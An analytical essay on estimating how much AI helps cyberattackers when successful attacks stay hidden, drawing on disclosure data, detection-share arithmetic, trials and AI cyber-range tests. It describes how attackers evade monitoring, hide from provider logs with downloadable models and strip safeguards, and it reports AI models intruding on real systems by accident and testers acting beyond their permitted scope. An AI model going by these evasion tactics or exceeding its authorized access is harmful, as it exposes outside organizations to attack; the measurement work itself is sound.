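# Measuring AI Uplift to Cyber Offense When Successful Attacks Stay Hidden

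## How vulnerabilities and attacks stay out of public view

AI uplift to cyber offense is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what they would have achieved without it. Attackers and defenders can both now use AI systems to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. A defender who finds a flaw usually reports it, which eventually leads to a public record. An attacker who finds the same flaw has good reason to keep it secret, because it loses much of its value once the software's maker fixes it. Anyone estimating uplift therefore has to work from incomplete evidence, partly because attackers deliberately hide what they find.

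### The basic terms

wolfSSL is an open-source library of cryptographic code that runs on billions of devices. Among other things it checks certificates, the files with which a website proves its identity. By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from the company Anthropic, had found an error in that check. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from that month, the model also constructed a way to forge certificates. An attacker who had it could have put up a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine to the bank's customers.

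The error in wolfSSL is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. The forging method is an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Many vulnerabilities are never turned into exploits. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) judged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit.

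Until wolfSSL's maintainers released a fix, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the vendor does not know of or has not yet patched. "Vendor" here includes volunteers who maintain free software. An exploited zero-day is one that attackers used before a patch existed. Disclosure means telling the vendor or the public about a vulnerability so that someone can fix it. A disclosed vulnerability usually receives a standard public identifier called a CVE, and the wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194. A stockpile is the set of vulnerabilities and exploits that an actor keeps secret for later use.

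Uplift is harder to attribute to a single flaw. If a criminal group had found the wolfSSL error with a model's help, the uplift would be the fraud this made possible minus the fraud the group would have committed by other means. If the group would have found the error unaided a month later, the model would have saved it a month.

### From discovery to the public record

Under coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement, a finder privately tells the vendor about a flaw and allows a fixed period, commonly 90 days, for a patch before the details become public. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a review led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that this practice is based on the assumption that discoveries are rare, so nobody else is likely to find the flaw while the vendor works on it. Anthropic applies the 90-day deadline to reports it makes before January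 1, 2027. For later reports, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes sooner. The target is seven days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

Any count of disclosed flaws therefore trails discovery by weeks or months, and Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities "a lagging indicator" of what its models can do. Such counts also miss many of the flaws found. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software over the previous year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, most of them directly and without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629. The work had led to 230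 CVE records, about one for every 22 reports, and 503 GitHub advisories, some of them for the same flaws.

Much of the drop comes from the human labor of reproducing, writing up and repairing each flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Some also ship a fix without publishing an advisory, so a flaw can be found, reported and fixed without leaving a public record. Anthropic wants its findings published, and for flaws it cannot yet describe, it posts a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the written details, so that readers can check the eventual report against it. Attackers don't give outsiders this kind of evidence about the flaws they find.

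A CVE record gives a publication date, the affected vendor, a severity rating and the type of weakness (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*), but it often omits how the flaw was found. Lbath and colleagues found that 43% of the records from 2026 name a finder, and that fewer than 3% name an AI system. They treat the AI figure as a lower bound because most records mention no tool.

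Attackers can still exploit a vulnerability after it becomes public, and those attacks may stay secret. In large organizations, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, and in the meantime attackers can study the patch to learn what it repairs. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

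### The path that leaves no record

Suppose instead that a criminal group finds the wolfSSL error first, tells nobody and adds the exploit to its stockpile. Months later, it imitates a bank's website, collects passwords from a few hundred customers and empties their accounts. The bank sees the fraud but blames careless customers. Nobody connects the losses with wolfSSL, and the flaw remains a zero-day on billions of devices.

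Governments also keep vulnerabilities secret. Some use an equities process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or retain it for their own operations. In China, newly discovered flaws go to the state, which either reports them to developers or keeps them for offensive use, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The secrecy can end when an investigator traces an attack back to the flaw or when another finder reports it. In the second case, the CVE record gives the publication date and perhaps the honest finder's name, but the earlier fraud stays hidden unless somebody looks for it. Earlier research that Lbath and colleagues cite put the average length of a zero-day attack at 312 days before disclosure. That average can include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

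Who can know of the flaw depends on the stage and on what the finder chose to do:

| Stage | If the finder reports the flaw | If the finder keeps the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder, and the AI provider if the model ran on its servers | The attacker, and the AI provider on the same condition |
| Waiting | The vendor, and any security firm that checks the report | The attacker, and any buyer or partner |
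| Patch or attack | The vendor, and anyone who studies the change to the code | The attacker, and the victim or its security firm if either notices |
| Afterwards | The public | Nobody new, unless an investigator traces the attack or someone else reports the flaw |

Unlike most other parties, the AI provider may have a log of the vulnerability being discovered. It has no such log when an attacker downloads a model and runs it on private hardware.

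### Unnoticed, unreported and hidden attacks

Many attacks go unnoticed without any special effort by the attacker. For example, in 2026 Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organizations during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found three such intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company did not find a fourth intrusion, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic had not intended to attack anyone and held the transcripts, yet it took about seven months to recognize the January intrusion, and a victim without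 those transcripts would have far less evidence.

Some victims notice an attack and repair the damage but don't report it, perhaps to protect their reputation or avoid a lawsuit. The bank in the example might discover the fake website, repay its customers and tell no one outside the bank. The remedy is largely administrative. IAPS recommends that the United States set up a Bureau of Cyber Statistics and make fuller use of a law on incident reporting by operators of critical infrastructure.

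An attack is hidden when the attacker tries to keep anyone from seeing it. This becomes strategic concealment when the attacker adapts to what observers watch. For example, an attacker may save an exploit for a few valuable targets, avoid networks with good monitoring, or choose a downloadable model so that no provider has a log of its use.

Of the reasons attacks stay hidden, only evasion by attackers changes in response to measurement. Suppose attackers break into 1,000 companies a year, and a security firm monitors a random tenth of all companies and detects every intrusion there. If the attackers ignore the monitoring, the firm sees about 100 intrusions and multiplies by ten to estimate a total of about 1,000. If it doubles its coverage, it sees about 200, multiplies by five and gets the same estimate. But if the attackers learn to recognize the monitoring and target other companies instead,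 the firm might see 10 intrusions with a tenth of companies covered and estimate 100. With a fifth covered, it might see 15 and estimate 75. The true total is still 1,000, so the extra monitoring has made the estimate slightly worse.

Victims may also become more guarded if reporting an attack brings a fine. An evaluator can study how the consequences of reporting affect companies through confidential surveys or by comparing places with different laws. Unlike an attacker who wants to keep using an exploit, a company has no interest in distorting the evaluator's estimate.

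### AI capability at the end of 2026

By November 2026 AI agents could find vulnerabilities in real software and prove them real without human help. Lbath and colleagues rated the published evidence by how much of the work was left to a human and how often the results were correct. In both discovery and proof, agents had reached expert correctness, the review's term for roughly nine sound results in ten. This was true at every level of access, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When a published tool used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a codebase in commercial use, 94.5% of its reports proved correct.

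The review stops at the proof that a flaw is real. Better evidence of what an attacker does next comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs several. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly protected systems, but AISI's ranges had no active defenses at the time, and it has since built harder ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest range.

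In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months, and Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months in October. The lag matters for concealment as much as for capability, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and use it without anyone else seeing their requests. Its developer cannot recall it.

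### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, specifically for security work. Its skill at finding and exploiting flaws came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Carlini and colleagues compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. That result is directly relevant to uplift because people who could not have done the work alone may gain the most.

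On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model but declined to release it to the public, offering access instead through Project Glasswing, a program for defenders. The launch text, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also mentions more than 40 other organizations without naming them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In May it reported that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, most of which had not yet appeared in any public record.

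Anyone who uses Project Glasswing as a natural experiment needs to know who had access and when. Mosk used it this way and found that disclosures by firms with access more than doubled relative to firms without it. He notes that launch partners were already using the model in March. Firms from China and Russia could never obtain it, nor could independent bug bounty researchers. On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. In October it announced that it would move Glasswing members into a broader program of tiered access for security professionals.

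### What the public record leaves out

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Records that vendors issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties such as outside researchers rose 1.6 times, which suggests that the owners of code have so far gained the most from AI discovery. The time from disclosure to the first listed attack hardly changed. Defenders may have kept up with the extra findings, or attackers may not yet use such AI systems at scale, or may use them in ways that the catalogs of attacks don't capture. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the records are not yet enough to distinguish these possibilities.

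More records of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter. Mosk notes that his data cover only disclosed vulnerabilities, not all the flaws that exist or all that anyone has discovered. Uplift to offense depends on the flaws that attackers find and keep secret, but the public record consists mostly of those that defenders find and choose to publish. A criminal group that used an open-weight model to find fifty flaws in 2026 and reported none would have added nothing to the 89,749.

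## Defining uplift and the part that cannot be seen

Suppose the criminal group that found fifty flaws with an open-weight model turns five of them into working exploits, breaks into three companies and steals $2 million. Without the model, it would have found ten flaws and built two exploits, but still broken into the same three companies and stolen the same $2 million. In this invented example, AI helped the group find five times as many flaws but steal no more money. An evaluator therefore has to decide first whether to estimate uplift in flaws found, exploits built, companies breached or money stolen.

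### Choosing the quantity

The main candidates for measuring uplift are vulnerabilities found, exploits built, successful operations and harm. A successful operation is a complete attack that reaches the attacker's goal, and AI could increase the number or size of these operations. Harm includes stolen money, lost data, interrupted services and the cost of repair.

These quantities can diverge because an attack can fail at any step. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a security company's tests of AI on real systems, gives several reasons why a discovered vulnerability may never lead to an attack. The flawed code may not run in the way customers have set up the product, an attacker's input may not reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into a route to anything valuable. Harm can also rise while the number of operations falls, for example if a gang stops attacking small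 shops and attacks one hospital instead.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a controlled study, shows how much the choice matters. Forty people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) had eight hours to attack identical copies of a simulated company network. Half worked with an AI agent and half without AI. The researchers also let the same agent work alone.

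| Who attacked | Valid findings | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 5.6 on average | 15% |
| People with AI | 15.3 on average | 65% |
| The agent alone | 22 | No |

The agent alone had more findings than the average person in either group, but it never got past the outer part of the network, while three of the 20 unaided people did. An evaluator who counted only findings would have missed the agent's failure to get inside. The agent's result comes from a single run, so another run might have gone further.

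AI can also increase the same quantity in different ways. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, where more people can launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attackers work faster or at greater scale. A hundred extra intrusions could come from one experienced gang working faster or from a hundred beginners who each succeed once. This matters to defenders because they may already know the gang's methods and infrastructure, while the beginners are new to them.

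### Naming the attackers and the baseline

Researchers don't agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. The research institute RAND has used the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, and AISI for the help that AI could give bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model, which involves no human comparison. Combining these figures would mix different quantities. Under the guidelines, each study should state the population, task, setting and AI system to which its result applies. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas the effect of AI may be zero or negative. For example, an attacker could lose time following a model's false leads.

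A definition of uplift needs to specify the attacker group because the same model may help one group far more than another. A beginner might use it to build a first working exploit, while a government team that already builds exploits might save a few days on each. An average over all attackers would describe neither group, and it would depend on whether the evaluator weights all attackers equally or gives more weight to those who can do the most damage.

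The no-AI baseline has to describe the same attackers over the same period. The previous year's total is a poor substitute because targets, defenses and criminal markets also change for reasons unrelated to AI. People who work without AI are also getting harder to find. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 159 had used AI tools for such work in the past year. The researchers recruited them through security communities and personal contacts, so the true share may be lower, but few of these respondents work under the conditions a no-AI baseline describes.

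An evaluator may need two baselines. Comparing attacks with AI to attacks without any AI measures AI's total effect, while comparing a newly released model to the best model attackers could already use measures the effect of that release, which will usually be smaller. A complete definition of uplift might be the number of successful intrusions into hospitals by criminal groups in 2026 minus the number the same groups would have achieved that year without any AI.

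### The observation equation

An evaluator who has settled on a definition still sees only some of the cases. The detection share is the fraction of real attacks of a given kind that ever enter the record the evaluator uses, such as a police register or a list of insurance claims. It connects the record with reality:

recorded cases = real cases × detection share

The real number is therefore the recorded number divided by the detection share. Doing this for two years and dividing the later result by the earlier one gives the true growth:

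true growth = recorded growth × (old detection share ÷ new detection share)

Growth is a ratio, so 1 means no change and 2 means a doubling. The equation assumes that every recorded case is real and appears once, so false alarms and duplicates must be removed first.

Here is an invented example. A national register lists 120 intrusions in 2025 and 120 in 2026. The evaluator believes that it captured between 20% and 60% of real intrusions in each year but has no better information. Recorded growth is 1, yet the true change could be anything from a fall to a third of the old level to a threefold rise:

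| Detection share in 2025 | Detection share in 2026 | Real intrusions in 2025 | Real intrusions in 2026 | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 600 | 200 | One third |
| 20% | 20% | 600 | 600 | 1 |
| 60% | 60% | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 60% | 20% | 200 | 600 | 3 |

In the middle two rows the detection share stays the same, so the register shows the correct proportional growth whether it captures a fifth of intrusions or three fifths. Secrecy distorts the trend only when the share of intrusions that stays hidden changes. It always lowers the recorded total, though, so an evaluator who wants the number of extra intrusions needs to know the detection share itself, as well as whether it is rising or falling.

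The extreme rows assume a large change in the share within a year, which can happen. A new law requiring companies to report intrusions could triple the share. It could fall by two thirds if attackers learned to avoid the networks that the register's contributors monitor.

### What narrows the range

If the register held 1,200 cases a year instead of 120, chance would matter less, but the range would still run from a third to threefold. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to learn something about the detection share.

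One way to narrow the estimate of true growth is to measure directly what share of intrusions the register captured in one of the years. For example, investigators might thoroughly examine a random sample of companies and conclude that the register captured 30% of intrusions in 2026. If the share for 2025 could still be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the true number of intrusions in 2026 would be between two thirds of the 2025 number and twice that number.

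Limits on how far the share could have moved narrow the range further. If the same firms used the same sensors under the same reporting rules, an evaluator might accept that the share rose or fell by at most a quarter of its old value. True growth then lies between 0.8 and about 1.33, even though nobody knows whether the share was nearer 20% or 60%. This assumption could fail if attackers changed their methods while the sensors stayed the same.

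Sometimes the evaluator knows only the direction in which detection changed. If detection has certainly not become worse, a flat count means that real intrusions didn't rise, and the range shrinks to between one third and 1. But better defensive tools don't establish this, because attackers' ability to hide may have improved more.

Counting each kind of attack separately can reveal growth that the total hides. In another invented example, a register records half of all noisy intrusions, such as ransomware that locks a company's files, and a tenth of quiet ones, such as long-term spying. In the first year there are 400 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and the register records 200 and 10. In the second year there are 300 noisy and 700 quiet, and it records 150 and 70. Actual intrusions have doubled from 500 to 1,000, but recorded intrusions have risen by only 5%, from 210 to 220. The register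 still records the same share of each kind, but its overall share has dropped from 42% to 22% because attackers have shifted towards quiet intrusions.

An evaluator who counted quiet cases separately would notice that they had risen sevenfold. But the starting count of 10 is small, and chance could easily have made it 5 or 15. Quiet cases also take longer to surface, so the evaluator should compare what the register held for each year after the same delay, say 12 months after the year's end.

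AI may itself raise or lower the detection share, since defenders can use it to search their logs and attackers can use it to disguise malicious code. AI-assisted intruders may also be less discreet. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with AI attacked or scanned systems outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with AI made 505 such attempts, and the other group made 8. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but the difference in how many people strayed remained when the researchers excluded those four. If real attackers behave similarly, their extra activity could trigger more alarms and make recorded attacks grow faster than attacks overall.

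### From growth to uplift

Suppose an evaluator knows that the true number of intrusions rose from 300 to 600. If it would have risen to between 400 and 550 without AI, because more companies had moved valuable data online, the uplift is between 50 and 200, not 300. Like the undetected attacks, the no-AI figure can't be observed, but better detection wouldn't reveal it.

Both problems arise in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report concludes that AI was contributing to faster and larger attacks but that its effect on how often attacks happen was unknown. A rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance, better detection or unrelated causes, and incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to identify the cause with confidence.

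They still judged that AI had very likely contributed to the increase in phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, because the task was well within AI's abilities and several sources had reported criminals using it. They judged AI's contribution to theft of data and credentials to be limited and probably secondary, although one source in that category recorded an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organizations. These judgments concern whether AI contributed, but an estimate of uplift also requires the size of the contribution. Known use of AI isn't enough to determine that, since a criminal may use a model in an attack that would have succeeded anyway. The assessment also dates from February 2026, before Mythos Preview and the models that followed it.

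### What a randomized trial adds

In a controlled trial, the evaluator watches every attempt, so the detection share is 100%. Random assignment also provides the missing baseline, because the people without AI show roughly what the AI group would have done without it. The drawback is that the participants aren't criminals and the targets aren't real companies.

AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, worked on network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The tasks formed three attack chains, which participants had eight hours to complete from start to finish. Half the participants could use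 AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control group had no AI.

AI's effect on completing the chains was generally not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly have produced differences as large as those the researchers saw. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

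In small groups, an 18-point difference can arise by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that about half of them finished. The usual 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points either way. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a stricter standard for new causal claims, which would require a difference of more than about 31 points. The trial is therefore consistent with both no effect and a substantial one, so it does not show that AI gave novices no help. The harder chains provide even less information about the size of the effect, because a task that everyone fails cannot reveal a difference between two groups.

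Novices gained most from AI on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than a steady advantage on every task. Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than those without, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out people who didn't finish, so those who finished with AI may have differed in skill from those who finished without it.

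Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial may therefore understate the help available to an attacker with an unrestricted model of equal ability.

A RAND retest soon made these results out of date. In June 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges for Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a computer by itself, using the models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for a total of under $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only a little, to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

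The retest had no control group and didn't test novices, so its relevance to uplift comes from comparison with the trial, where people without AI almost never completed the harder challenges. If a novice can install Claude Code and copy a simple prompt, as Sperisen and colleagues argue, uplift on those challenges is now close to the maximum the test can measure. The retest used newer models and replaced the chatbot with an agent, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by building on what another model had already done to the target.

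The trial's models dated from August 2025 or earlier and were at least nine months old when RAND published the results. A careful trial takes months, so an evaluator should read its result as an estimate for one set of models used in one way.

The study by Yu and colleagues supports this reading. The researchers paired participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose the model partly because it would help with authorized testing without frequent refusals. The agent raised typical performance much more than top performance. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI produced more findings, a statistically significant result, but the best individual score came from someone working without AI. The unaided group also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them of high or critical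 severity.

### What models can do alone

AISI's tests measure what a model can do with almost no human involvement once someone gives it a target and network access. An unskilled attacker with the same model and setup could achieve at least as much. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

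The other kind is the cyber range. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment.

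Later models and versions went further:

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

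The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also explains that part of the institute's test suite had become too easy for the strongest models. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle.

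AISI meant Zero Energy to be a harder target. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no route planted by its designers, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

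AISI believes these results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" under its safety framework. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Success on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. This success is harder to attribute to hints that designers left in an artificial network.

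The conditions still favored the attacker. OpenAI's models had their cyber safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. No security team was watching Zero Energy, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. In AISI's earlier ranges, the attacker also started with access to the network. Attackers succeeded significantly less often when *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* added AI agents to simulated networks as active defenders.

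The tests of Mythos Preview had no defenders, which limits what their results can add to the observation equation. Triggering an alarm carried no penalty, so a quiet takeover and a conspicuous one counted the same. The results help an evaluator judge how many attacks might now be possible, but they provide almost no information about how many would be recorded.

### The dispute over capability tests

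Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that capability tests don't measure real-world risk. A risk assessment has to identify a danger and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability test identifies the danger and helps estimate its frequency, but the rest of the assessment depends on whether attackers adopt the technology and what they do with it.

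Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group saw phishing rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly. It attributed the drop to the closure of a service that had given away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reason that if losing free domains could reduce phishing so sharply, writing the emails was probably not what had limited it. They add that some scammers write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincing AI-written emails are would then measure a skill that those scammers don't want.

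They see a similar pattern in research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so that an AI system misreads them. The founding paper has more than 18,000 citations, yet they found no documented case of criminals using the field's central mathematical technique to cause harm in a working system.

The phishing evidence is weaker than it looks because it consists of recorded cases. Phishing messages have to reach their victims, so a larger share of them may be detected than of secret intrusions. But victims may fail to recognize or report a well-written message, so phishing could have grown while complaints stayed flat. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say that the cause of the trend is unclear and that attackers may be adopting AI slowly. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it very likely that AI had contributed to a rise in phishing.

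Their central point still holds, since a test score doesn't measure how many people will attack. But tests can measure several of the factors that adoption depends on. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four: lower costs, the ability to attack many targets at once, ease of use for people with little skill, and the ability to evade defenses. RAND's retest addressed cost and ease of use, and the Zero Energy results include the price of each run. These tests also cover long sequences of steps, so they are less likely than a test of email writing to measure a skill that doesn't limit attackers. The main gap is evasion, which tests with active defenders would help to measure.

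Rodriguez and colleagues offer a more systematic link between tests and attacks. They collected typical attacks from threat intelligence and more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, and looked for the stages that took attackers the most time, skill or money. They propose testing whether a model makes those stages easier, faster or less expensive, and compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. A model that halves the effort of an already easy step would barely change the total, while one that halves months of vulnerability research could change which attacks are worth attempting. Their own test is out of date, since the model they used, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of 50 challenges. Their basket of attacks also has a bias that newer models won't remove, because it contains only detected attacks and so misses methods that attackers have kept hidden.

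Tests can also show that a novice could carry out an attack when no novice is yet known to have done so. Evidence of adoption comes from attacks that have already happened, and for hidden attacks it may arrive a year or more later.

### What is possible and what attackers do

A successful test shows that an attack is possible under the test's conditions, but a failed test shows much less. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests than the earlier one, and AISI expected further improvement with a larger computing budget. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders using better supporting software have sometimes obtained better results from a model than its developer did before release. They also warn that tests can overstate a model's ability when its training data included the answers.

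The number of attacks also depends on things that none of these tests measures, such as how many capable groups choose to attack and how often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups could break into a certain kind of network without AI and that tests show 2,000 could do so with it. If 5% of the 1,800 newly capable groups attack once a year, AI adds 90 attempts a year. If half of them do, it adds 900. The test results are the same in both cases. Quantitative risk models need this percentage, and they usually take it from expert judgment or from records that capture an unknown share of attacks.

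The 200 groups that were already capable make the calculation harder. Each has to decide whether a target is worth the risk of exposing a zero-day exploit. AI may help them build exploits faster than they find such targets, in which case their stockpiles would grow while their number of attacks stayed the same.

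## When attackers use a hidden vulnerability and when they wait

Two groups that each hold ten zero-day exploits may carry out different numbers of attacks. One might use all ten this month, while the other saves nine for a crisis that never comes. An evaluator who sees attacks double can't tell from the count alone whether attackers have built more exploits or are using the ones they already had sooner.

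### The choice between using and keeping

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the choice between attacking now and waiting, for a single holder with a single exploit. In each period, say a year, the holder learns the current stakes, s, defined as what it would gain by attacking now. It knows how likely various future stakes are, but not when they will arise. Using the exploit may reveal it to defenders, but if the holder waits, someone else may find the flaw and get it patched.

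Two probabilities describe these risks. Stealth (S) is the chance that the exploit still works next period if the holder uses it now, and persistence (P) is the same chance if the holder leaves it unused. The discount factor (w) converts next period's gains into today's value, so if w is 0.95, a dollar next period is worth 95 cents now. V is the value of holding the exploit, counting all its likely future uses.

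Using the exploit brings s now and leaves an expected future value of wSV. Keeping it leaves wPV. The holder should therefore attack when

s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is what the holder gives up by attacking, because using the exploit lowers its chance of survival by P − S. Axelrod and Iliev use "threshold" for the lowest stakes that justify an attack. High persistence raises the threshold because an unused exploit is more likely to still work later. High stealth lowers it because the holder can probably use the exploit again. In one of the paper's examples, a die roll sets the stakes, w is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. A holder with 10% persistence should attack on any roll, while one with 100% persistence should wait for a 4 or higher.

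V in turn depends on the threshold, T:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + Pr(s < T) × wPV

Here G(T) is the average stakes in the periods when the holder attacks.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, w is 0.95 and stealth is 0.5. A holder with threshold T attacks with probability 1 − T, and gains (1 + T)/2 on average when it does. Putting these into the equation and solving for V gives

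V = ½(1 − T²) ÷ [1 − wP + (1 − T) × w(P − S)]

At the best threshold, T equals w(P − S)V. Substituting for V leaves a quadratic equation:

T² − 2kT + 1 = 0, where k = 1 + (1 − wP) ÷ [w(P − S)]

Its solution between 0 and 1 is T = k − √(k² − 1).

| Step | P = 0.98 | P = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − wP | 0.069 | 0.240 |
| w(P − S) | 0.456 | 0.285 |
| k | 1.151 | 1.842 |
| Threshold T | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Value V | 1.27 | 1.04 |
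| Chance of use in a period | 42% | 70% |

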